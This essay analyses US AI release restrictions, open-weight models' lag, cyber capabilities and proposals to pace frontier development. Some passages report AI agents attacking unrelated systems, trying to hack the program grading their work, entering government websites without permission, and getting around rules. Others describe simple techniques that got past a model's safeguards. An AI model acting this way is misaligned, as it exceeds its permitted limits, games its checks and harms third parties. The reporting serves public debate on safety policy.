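A delay does a US developer little harm if all its rivals have to wait as long, but Washington can't make Chinese developers wait. Some critics conclude that holding back American models achieves nothing. They argue that while the government delays a US model, developers elsewhere keep releasing theirs, often as open weights, so customers switch to those and the US lead in publicly available models shrinks. Attackers can also download a foreign model that hacks about as well, so these critics think the restriction takes business from American companies without protecting anyone.

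The argument combines a claim about customers with a claim about attackers, and one can be true without the other. A company that wants a model to answer customers' emails cares about price and general ability and has no use for a model that can take over a corporate network.

The claim about attackers also depends on timing. Suppose an open-weight model will match a new US model in five months. If the developer delays general sale by six weeks, attackers who could get around the US model's safeguards wait six weeks longer for that level of ability. If the developer never sells it to the public, they wait five months. A restriction can therefore give defenders more time, but never more than the US model's lead over the best open-weight model. It is pointless from the start only if an open-weight model is already as good.

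### Nine months minus two

In June, Andrew Curran estimated that Chinese models were roughly nine months behind American ones. He expected them to start closing the gap immediately if every American release became slow and staggered. He predicted that users would eventually have open models as good as anything they could buy, which would destroy the American companies' business. He thought the US government would restrict or ban Chinese models rather than let that happen.

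Mowshowitz accepted that the lead is nine months. A two-month review would cut it to seven, which he said "still seems like enough", but he thought a much longer delay would be a lot scarier.

They disagreed mainly about whether the loss repeats. If the government delays every US release by two months, each model arrives two months late, so the US lead in publicly released models shrinks by two months once. It would keep shrinking only if the delays grew longer or American development slowed down. The loss could even be smaller than two months, because Chinese developers may learn partly from American models' answers, through distillation, in which case later US releases would also delay some Chinese progress.

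Mowshowitz's subtraction is sound, but the nine months he started from was too long by most measures.

### Measuring the public lead

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) compared models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The model scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before that release.

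By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no open-weight model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 29 days since its release. The lag grows by a day each day and drops only when a better open-weight model is released, so measuring it only on release days gives the smallest figures.

The lag also varies widely between models. Raschka found that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December.

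Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, showed the best open-weight models lagging closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The lag was longer on cyber ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

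The table repeats the June subtraction with these figures. The 43 days are a full 30-day government review followed by a 13-day partner stage like GPT-5.6's. Raschka's figures start from public release, so they already reflect any delay before it. The table shows the effect of a further delay.

| Estimate of the lead | Days | After a 43-day delay | After a two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in June: nine months | 274 | 231 | 213 |
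| Raschka, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out | 64 | 21 | 3 |
| Raschka, on 3 December | 93 | 50 | 32 |
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May | 122 | 79 | 61 |
| Epoch AI, cyber ability, October | 183 to 213 | 140 to 170 | 122 to 152 |

By the measure that gives the shortest lead, the two-month review that seemed acceptable in June would have given Fable 5.1 three days on sale before anyone could download an equally capable model. A 43-day delay would have left three weeks. Either delay would be serious for a company that has to earn back its training costs before rivals catch up. The lead in cyber capabilities would still have been months long after either delay.

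### Why the measures differ

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, trailed US models by three to seven months, depending on the test. It equalled GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis' main index, which yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* counts as a lag of 3.4 months. But CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The UK's AI Security Institute agreed about short, narrow cyber tasks, but found GLM-5.2 closer to Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on longer simulated attacks.

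Part of the difference comes from public tests. A model may have seen their questions in training, and its developer can train it on similar ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on those with private data. The nine-month gap cited in the June debate was about right by the second measure.

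How far Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the leading closed model depends heavily on the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis revised its main index in October, and private questions or answers now account for 60% of the score. Kimi was 3 points behind on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The private questions and answers can't explain the whole change, because the firm also replaced some tests with harder ones in science and programming. Kimi had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer work, but on a scientific version of that test it scored 34%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

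Moonshot had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights when Artificial Analysis published those results. The best models that people could download were 26 points behind the leader. Counting a promised release can therefore make the lead look much smaller than it is for someone who needs the weights today.

Since then the gap in points has grown. On 8 December no Chinese model was in the index's top ten, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, up from a gap of 4 points in January. Much of the increase came from the new tests, which added 9 points to the gap in October. The gap also grew recently because American models improved faster. In just over a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

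The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one can grow in points while barely changing in days. Anthropic's release of Fable 5.2 widened the gap in scores, but it didn't change the date when an American model had first reached Kimi's score, which Raschka uses to measure the lag. The gap in points matters more to a customer choosing a model today, because it shows how much better the best American model is, while the lag in days matters more to a developer that wants to know how long it can charge extra.

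Trend lines are a poor guide to when open models will catch up. In June, Dborin (2026) projected in *Prediction* that they would do so around 3 December 2026, based on the recent trend on Artificial Analysis' index. On that day, Raschka still measured a lag of 93 days. Dborin himself had doubted the projection. When he repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed flat at just under five months.

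American developers also have far more computing power than Chinese developers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite this, but their shortage of computing power is a reason to doubt that they would catch up just because American releases were delayed by a few weeks.

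### What downloadable models can attack

The release of GLM-5.2 was an early test of the claim about attackers. Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) notes that Z.ai released the model the day after the June directive and promised access without borders. TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026), summarising a CNBC report, says the model was reportedly on a par with leading US laboratories on certain cybersecurity benchmarks.

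CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. So in June the restrictions did keep attackers from capabilities they couldn't get by downloading a model. But according to Anthropic, an older Kimi model could also find the flaws behind the Fable 5 directive.

By September the gap was smaller. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build working attacks from start to finish without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got around its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had its own restricted release to defend, but others have also found the model dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists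 a test in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. It used them to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of its next model by removing cyberattack material from the training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the change undid about a sixth of the improvement. If hacking ability comes largely from being good at programming, as the British testers believe, a developer can't remove much of it by leaving out material on attacks.

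Kimi K3.1 Pro still reached the level of Claude Mythos 5, which the US government had restricted. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Kimi was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest simulation, though both Astra models have.

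Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its partners on 9 June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights 148 days later. Restricting Mythos 5 could therefore have gained defenders roughly 148 days at most. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It thinks the gap has stayed about the same since July.

The value of that time depends on how defenders used it. Fasano and colleagues report that Project Glasswing's members used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in critical software before attackers had similar models. Finding a flaw doesn't fix it, and the Firefox test shows that even a published fix can help an attacker until users receive it. Still, many defenders got to search for flaws first, which is evidence against the view that the restriction protected no one.

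### Whether customers are switching

OpenRouter lets software developers use many companies' models with one account. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024. In 2026, they accounted for roughly 61% of usage among the top models.

The 61% figure is a share of the tokens processed by OpenRouter's most popular models, not of the money spent on them, so it makes cheap models look bigger. If Chinese models cost a fifth as much per token as the others (an invented price), 61% of the tokens would bring in only about 24% of the revenue. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, because the service is designed to let them choose between models.

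The figures don't show OpenRouter's share of the whole market, but they clearly leave out most of it. They exclude, for example, someone who uses ChatGPT's website, or a bank that buys directly from Anthropic or runs an open model on its own machines. The 61% is therefore not the Chinese models' share of the world's AI use.

The figure is also weak evidence that restrictions drive customers away. Graylin and Rosenwasser published it on 1 July, less than three weeks after the June directive, and the growth had been under way since late 2024. Price is a more likely cause. TechCentral.ie reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek to cut costs, and that Coinbase and Shopify have used Chinese models for the same reason.

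Companies can save money by using open models because many jobs don't need the best model. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and favours open AI, estimates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that open models lag by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, but that either kind can do work that takes a person less than eight hours. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), an article in the newsletter Interconnects, similarly predicts that open models will gain ground mainly in repetitive automated work. It also notes that many people still pay for the most capable closed model because it keeps making new tasks possible.

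A release restriction affects those customers most, and for them a Chinese model several months behind is a poor substitute. Companies that only need a cheap model may already have switched, whatever Washington does. But Chinese models aren't always cheaper. Huxiu reports that GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on Artificial Analysis' tests in December, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 15 points higher and cost $1.01.

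Switching to a Chinese model doesn't always send business to China either. An American company can download the weights and run them in an American data centre. The US developer then loses a sale, but the Chinese developer may earn nothing. The Chinese developer also can't switch the downloaded model off, which is part of the attraction for customers who remember what happened in June.

### If China restricts too

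The argument assumes that Chinese models will stay freely available. The Chinese government already reviews models. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, every public service must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it opens, and more than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025. This process has not stopped Chinese companies from publishing the weights of strong models, including GLM-5.3, which has weak safeguards.

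On 16 October the Chinese government went further and proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

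The draft has wide exemptions. It doesn't cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, so a foreign customer could keep using a model that runs in China. It also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, which includes Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. A developer might need a licence before publishing a future model's weights, though the draft offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

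As drafted, the rules would therefore leave American developers with nearly as much competition as before. But they would let Chinese officials stop a particular set of weights from leaving the country. If China blocked the strongest models this way, American officials could hold back their own with less fear that attackers would download a Chinese equivalent.

A Chinese company can also withhold its weights without being ordered to. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November, claimed that it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and did not release the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (November 2026). Withholding the weights was not new for Alibaba, since an earlier flagship, Qwen3-Max, was also available only as a hosted service in 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. Alibaba has an ordinary commercial reason to sell access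 to its best model instead of giving it away.

Keeping weights private helps security more than it helps American sales. Alibaba can watch for abuse of a hosted model and cut off attackers, but it can still compete for every customer Anthropic loses. If more Chinese companies kept their weights private, the claim that attackers can get the same ability anyway would weaken, but the commercial pressure on Washington would remain.

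### When the weights are already out

Mowshowitz expected open models to reach Mythos's level "within a year or so" of June. Judging by AISI's tests of Mythos 5, it took about five months. The threshold for covered frontier models is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether Kimi K3.1 Pro is above it. But anyone can download Kimi, and it performs like a model that Anthropic has never put on general sale.

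The US government could keep restricting American models at that level. This would still hinder attackers who can't set up a large open model or who rely on a hosted service, but skilled attackers would lose little. Or it could allow the release of those models and restrict only stronger ones, such as a version of Astra with looser safeguards. The second option fits the evidence better, because the stronger models can do things that no downloadable model has yet done. Officials would have to raise the threshold each time open models caught up, and on current estimates each restriction would lose most of its value after four to seven months.

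Washington could instead try to restrict the open models themselves. Mozilla reports that the government debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. The voluntary framework doesn't cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Amazon was able to publish Ergo's weights on 1 December, although by Raschka's measure the model's general ability equals that of Fable 5, which the Commerce Department had forced offline in June. Ergo may be much worse at hacking, which the measure doesn't test separately.

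Mowshowitz thinks a ban could stop most use of open models fairly easily, because any firm with a presence in the United States would comply, whatever the legal basis. Cloud providers would stop hosting the models, and large businesses would stop using them. The government could also press American developers not to publish weights in the first place, the only stage at which it can fully prevent a release.

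The restrictions couldn't stop a determined person from running a Chinese model privately or renting a server in China. The size of a model can be some obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz, and even compressed to half a byte each they take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold. But a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service can rent or buy machines that are big enough, and nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

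A ban would therefore mainly affect people who obey the law, including defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a criminal gang can. That is a good reason to worry about the next release of weights, but a ban on American use wouldn't slow the gang down.

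Washington could keep dangerous weights from attackers only if the developer's own government helped before publication. Curran thought it possible but unlikely that China would agree to the same staggered release schedule. Mowshowitz wanted the United States to try, because it had just shown that it would make real sacrifices for security and could ask for something in return. China's October draft at least lists misuse as a concern, but it treats open-source exports more leniently, which would have to change for the strongest models.

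## Whether holding back releases slows development

Even if China agreed to stagger its releases, developers in both countries could keep training stronger models at full speed. In June, when some people were calling the American restrictions a pause or a victory for safety, Andrew Curran replied that the policy limited how fast companies could release models, "not how fast they can train them". Mowshowitz quoted him and agreed.

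"Slowdown" can mean later public access to new models, slower progress inside the companies, or slower use of AI in the economy. A release restriction always delays public access, but it doesn't necessarily cause the other two.

Short restrictions probably have little effect on the economy, because most businesses don't depend on the newest model. Anthropic's customers could still use its older models while Fable 5 was offline for 19 days. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, refers to Fable 5's "relatively low adoption rate". The technology writer Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, noted in August that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon had said they were comfortable with other companies leading at the frontier. He wondered whether a good enough model at a reasonable price would soon matter more than the best one.

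### A fixed delay and a growing one

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months and each one scores 10 points higher on some test than the last. The table shows the month customers would get each model under three kinds of review.

| Model | Month the developer finishes it if nothing holds up its work | Release after a one-month review | Release if each review takes a month longer than the last | Release after a one-month review, if work on the next model has to wait for it |
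|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| 4 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 16 |

If each model is reviewed for a month before release, customers get every model a month late, but they still get a new one every four months. The models they can buy improve by 2.5 points a month, the same rate as without the review.

Suppose a developer finishes a model every four months, each 10 points better than the last, and each review takes a month longer than the one before. The public then gets a new model every five months, and public progress falls from 2.5 points a month to 2, a fifth slower. In general, if a developer finishes a model every T months and each review takes g months longer than the last, the public rate of progress is T/(T + g) of the developer's own rate. The length of the first review doesn't affect this rate.

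The developer's own progress slows only in the last column, where it can't start a new model until the review of the previous one ends. A one-month review then adds a month to every cycle, so the developer finishes its fourth model in month 15 instead of month 12.

The last two columns show the same release dates, but in one the developer has a growing stock of unreleased models, and in the other it has slowed development. Outsiders can't tell from release dates alone which is happening.

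Mowshowitz expected everyone to be "a fixed amount behind" where they would otherwise have been. Curran predicted that the gap between the models companies have and those the public can use would "steadily widen". A fixed delay can also widen the gap if progress speeds up, because models then improve more during the same wait.

Publicly visible release delays fell from 13 days for GPT-5.6 to one day for GPT-6 Astra. The June order caps the government's review, which is not public, at 30 days.

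### Lost income and lost feedback

A developer that earns less from one model may spend less on training the next one, and a developer with fewer users learns less about where its models fail. The table leaves out both effects.

Curran predicted that open models would destroy Western developers' businesses. If he is right, the policy does eventually slow development, because a company without customers can't pay for training. Yet he said the policy did not slow development "in any way".

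In UBS's milder scenario, fear of new restrictions reduces spending on training. There is no sign of this yet, since spending on computing has kept growing.

A moderate loss of income might also matter less than it would have a few years ago. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that better methods had become the main source of growth in models' abilities, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. He still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to run experiments, produce training data and carry out the later stages of training. A company that lost a large part of its income would have to cut back on all of these.

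There is even less evidence on whether losing feedback from public users slows development, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much a few weeks without it sets a developer back. Outsiders do find important problems, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5's safeguards. But during a staged release, a developer still gets feedback from its partners and its own staff. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its own products and systems, so the company learns a lot about how its models program before any customer uses them.

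Holding a model back could even speed up research slightly. A developer can't run experiments on computers that are busy answering customers.

### What the companies have not released

In August, Anthropic published a risk report that described two models it had not released, which it called Model 1 and Model 2. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos 5. Model 2 was "somewhat more capable", and Anthropic planned to use it only internally.

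According to Mowshowitz's review, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Model 2 led by only 1.5 points on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined index. Mowshowitz equated that lead with about a month of progress, but suspected that the index understated Model 2's abilities because Anthropic had not polished the model's general skills.

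The research test is also an imperfect measure of progress. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on it, more than its successor, Mythos 5, which came out two months later. Model 2's lead may partly reflect training for Anthropic's own work, which Mowshowitz suggests as one possible reason for not selling the model. He also suggests that Anthropic may have thought the model too dangerous or worried that it would help competitors catch up.

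Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was "not slowing development broadly" while keeping Model 2 off the market.

The gap was larger by autumn. In December, Anthropic published index scores for three more unreleased models. 机器之心 lists the scores as 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released, scored 179.4. By 4 December, the company had not released anything as good as its September model.

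The US government's restrictions account for little of that gap, since Fable 5.2 went on general sale with no public waiting period. Some of the gap is normal, because developers need time to test a finished model and make it cheap enough to sell.

OpenAI also has stronger models than it sells. On 6 October it posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). In *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), Mowshowitz reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each. The manuscripts show that the model could do original mathematics on a large scale, but measuring how far it was ahead of publicly available models would require giving GPT-6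 Astra the same 4,000 problems.

The gap between companies' internal and released models matters for the speed of development because companies use their unreleased models to build the next ones, and restrictions on sales don't cover that use. Benzinga reports that Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, later examined this from inside the company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

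### The call for pacing

In mid-September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to improve their models' abilities more slowly so that work on safety could keep up (Amodei, 2026).

One of Amodei's reasons was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face's, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

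His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He noted that some forms of cooperation would need government support for legal reasons.
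- The United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, above all China, while recognising how hard it would be to check compliance.

Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models. He thought calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. But he argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could now greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

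In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reported that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favourably. Karpf agreed that competition was pushing companies to take risks but objected to letting the industry police itself. He also pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race it wanted to slow. In August, Siegler had already listed self-interested reasons for such caution: companies might want to shut out competitors, cut spending before going public, or hide a shortage of computing power. Customers later sued Anthropic, OpenAI and two rivals, alleging that their leaders' support for slowing down was an illegal agreement.

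President Trump rejected calls for an AI slowdown within days. On 13 September, he said the warnings were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", which he did not identify. He also said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. He wanted the companies to take the lead in making AI safer.

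Trump's answer was consistent with his administration's restrictions on releases. He can want American developers to advance as fast as possible and still want to keep their newest models from foreigners and criminals. If Curran is right that restricting releases slows development only a little, Trump can pursue both aims.

The White House later adopted part of Amodei's programme. It invited AI executives to meet Trump on 29 September and has since issued an Accord on Super Intelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the accord supports steps similar to his proposal for outside evaluators. He also praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Neither the accord nor the hotline limits how fast a company can improve its models. To set such limits, Amodei proposed that Congress pass a law that would include speed limits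 to stop AI from fully taking over its own development.

### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had begun to hold back before Amodei's essay. On 8 August, The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that the company was pausing some internal work on GPT-6 Astra and delaying its wider release because it had proved much better at hacking than earlier models. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out plans for more secure research systems, closer monitoring of models' reasoning and more alignment research. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first report of a pause.

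In the second half of September, OpenAI disclosed more cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including some that entered government websites without permission. It paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

On 28 September OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the company's own researchers had raised the security concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that improvement against unauthorised behaviour. An agent that keeps trying when it is blocked is more useful, but it may also try to get around rules it is supposed to obey.

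OpenAI was worried about what GPT-6.1 Astra might do on its own, so giving it only to vetted customers would not have solved the problem. The government's restrictions in June, by contrast, were about who might use a model.

The decision did not stop OpenAI's other releases. By the next day, the company had released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol. Customers missed one version of Astra, but by 17 November, about seven weeks later, they had GPT-6.2 Astra, which was stronger than the original. The quick succession suggests that OpenAI treated the fault as something to fix in the next version rather than a reason to stop building stronger models.

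### What a speed limit would measure

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limiting development itself. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor them well enough.

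Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing its own figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed limit. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. 机器之心 gives the losses and index scores of several OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
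|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan also argues that developers could make their pretraining loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, because customers pay for the finished model and never see that loss. A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that, according to Anthropic's reply, developers could use the wait to find better training methods.

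Anthropic has some evidence that stronger pretraining makes models better behaved. It gave four models the same training after pretraining and scored their misbehaviour in an automated audit, where lower is better. The smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to detect that it was being tested. Anthropic also has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to keep training larger models.

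A limit based on computing power would be no better. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, the threshold for a frontier model under California's and New York's laws.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) wrote *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They agree that companies could manipulate the loss measure, but think a limit on it would still be good, though less good than other proposals. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up research.

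He also supports a waiting period before a company uses a new model for its own research on AI capabilities. This would affect development directly, as in the last column of the timeline. If a developer finished a model every 120 days and then waited 10 days before using it to build the next one, the wait would slow its progress by at most about 8%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

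### Whether the frontier slowed

Figures Anthropic published in December show that the frontier was still advancing in August, when Siegler thought it looked "sort of paused". From June to November, the best models Anthropic sold gained 9.5 index points, or 1.9 a month. Its unreleased models gained 10.5 points between August and November, or 3.5 a month. Before Mythos Preview, the trend had been about 15.5 points a year, or 1.3 a month, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

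These comparisons are rough because the older scores may not be on quite the same scale, Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings, and three unreleased models are too few to establish a trend. But the comparisons fit Curran's prediction of a widening gap. At the older rate, customers who waited 43 days for a model missed about 2 points of improvement. At 3.5 points a month, they would miss about 5 over the same delay.

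OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. By November it had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732 on the company's own code, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, even though it had paused some training in August and September. 机器之心 cites METR's estimate that OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026. METR did not find a speed-up of that size in the models' measured abilities, so the loss figures probably exaggerate how much development accelerated. In a separate study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

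The pauses may still have slowed OpenAI somewhat. Without them, it might have had the November model in October, but outsiders cannot check this.

The clearest attempt to slow development came too late to show up in these figures. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks while it works on alignment and on protecting its weights from theft. Unlike a release restriction, this delays development itself. But a single delay sets later models back by about the length of that delay, or by less if Anthropic finds better training methods in the meantime. The company would have to wait again before each new generation to lower its rate of progress.

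## Whether restricted access concentrates power

A leading company loses less from a slowdown than one trying to catch up, so critics were suspicious of the calls for pacing. Release restrictions raise a similar suspicion. When few can use a model, the companies on the partner lists may gain an advantage over their competitors. Officials who approve the lists gain power over the developers, and the United States gains power over every country that depends on its models.

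### What early access is worth

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview for defensive security work with some of the world's largest companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to CEI, a free-market think tank. These partners could search their own software for flaws before attackers had a similar model. Smaller competitors had to wait, which gave their customers a reason to move to a supplier with better defences.

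The value of a head start depends on its length. GPT-5.6's partners had exclusive access to the model for 13 days, which is about 7% of a six-month product development cycle, and few markets get a new leader in that time.

The advantage is larger in security work, where it continues after general release. A security firm with access to Mythos 5.2 can run simulated attacks that Fable 5.2's safeguards may block. A rival that Anthropic turns down has to use the safeguarded version or a weaker model for as long as the policy lasts.

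Anthropic has a good answer to the complaint about large partners, because billions of people use Apple's, Google's and Microsoft's software, and fixing it protects far more people than fixing a small company's product would. Anthropic added 150 organisations to the list in June, and cyber and biomedical organisations can now apply for Mythos 5.2. But Anthropic still decides who gets access, sometimes together with the government.

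CEI also quotes a warning from antitrust experts that Glasswing "risks violating Section 1 of the Sherman Antitrust Act". That section bans companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer acting alone can usually choose its customers, but the legal risk would be much greater if the members agreed among themselves to keep a competitor out.

### Rules that only some companies have read

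Developers the government hasn't consulted can't read the framework that may one day apply to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft before the August deadline. A White House official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

On 4 August, several companies went to Washington to review the draft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) names Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and mentions various smaller companies. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their conversations. Both accounts can be true if a few small firms attended and most got no invitation. Meta and Nvidia have published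 open-weight models, so some attendees knew the problems of releasing weights, but both are established companies.

Suppose two developers plan to release a powerful model next spring, but only one has read the framework. That developer knows what security and confidentiality arrangements the government expects, and can hire people and set up systems while its model is still in training. The other can ask officials whether its model meets the threshold, as the June order allows, but it learns what arrangements they expect much later. If it then needs two months to prepare, it falls two months behind a competitor whose model may be no safer.

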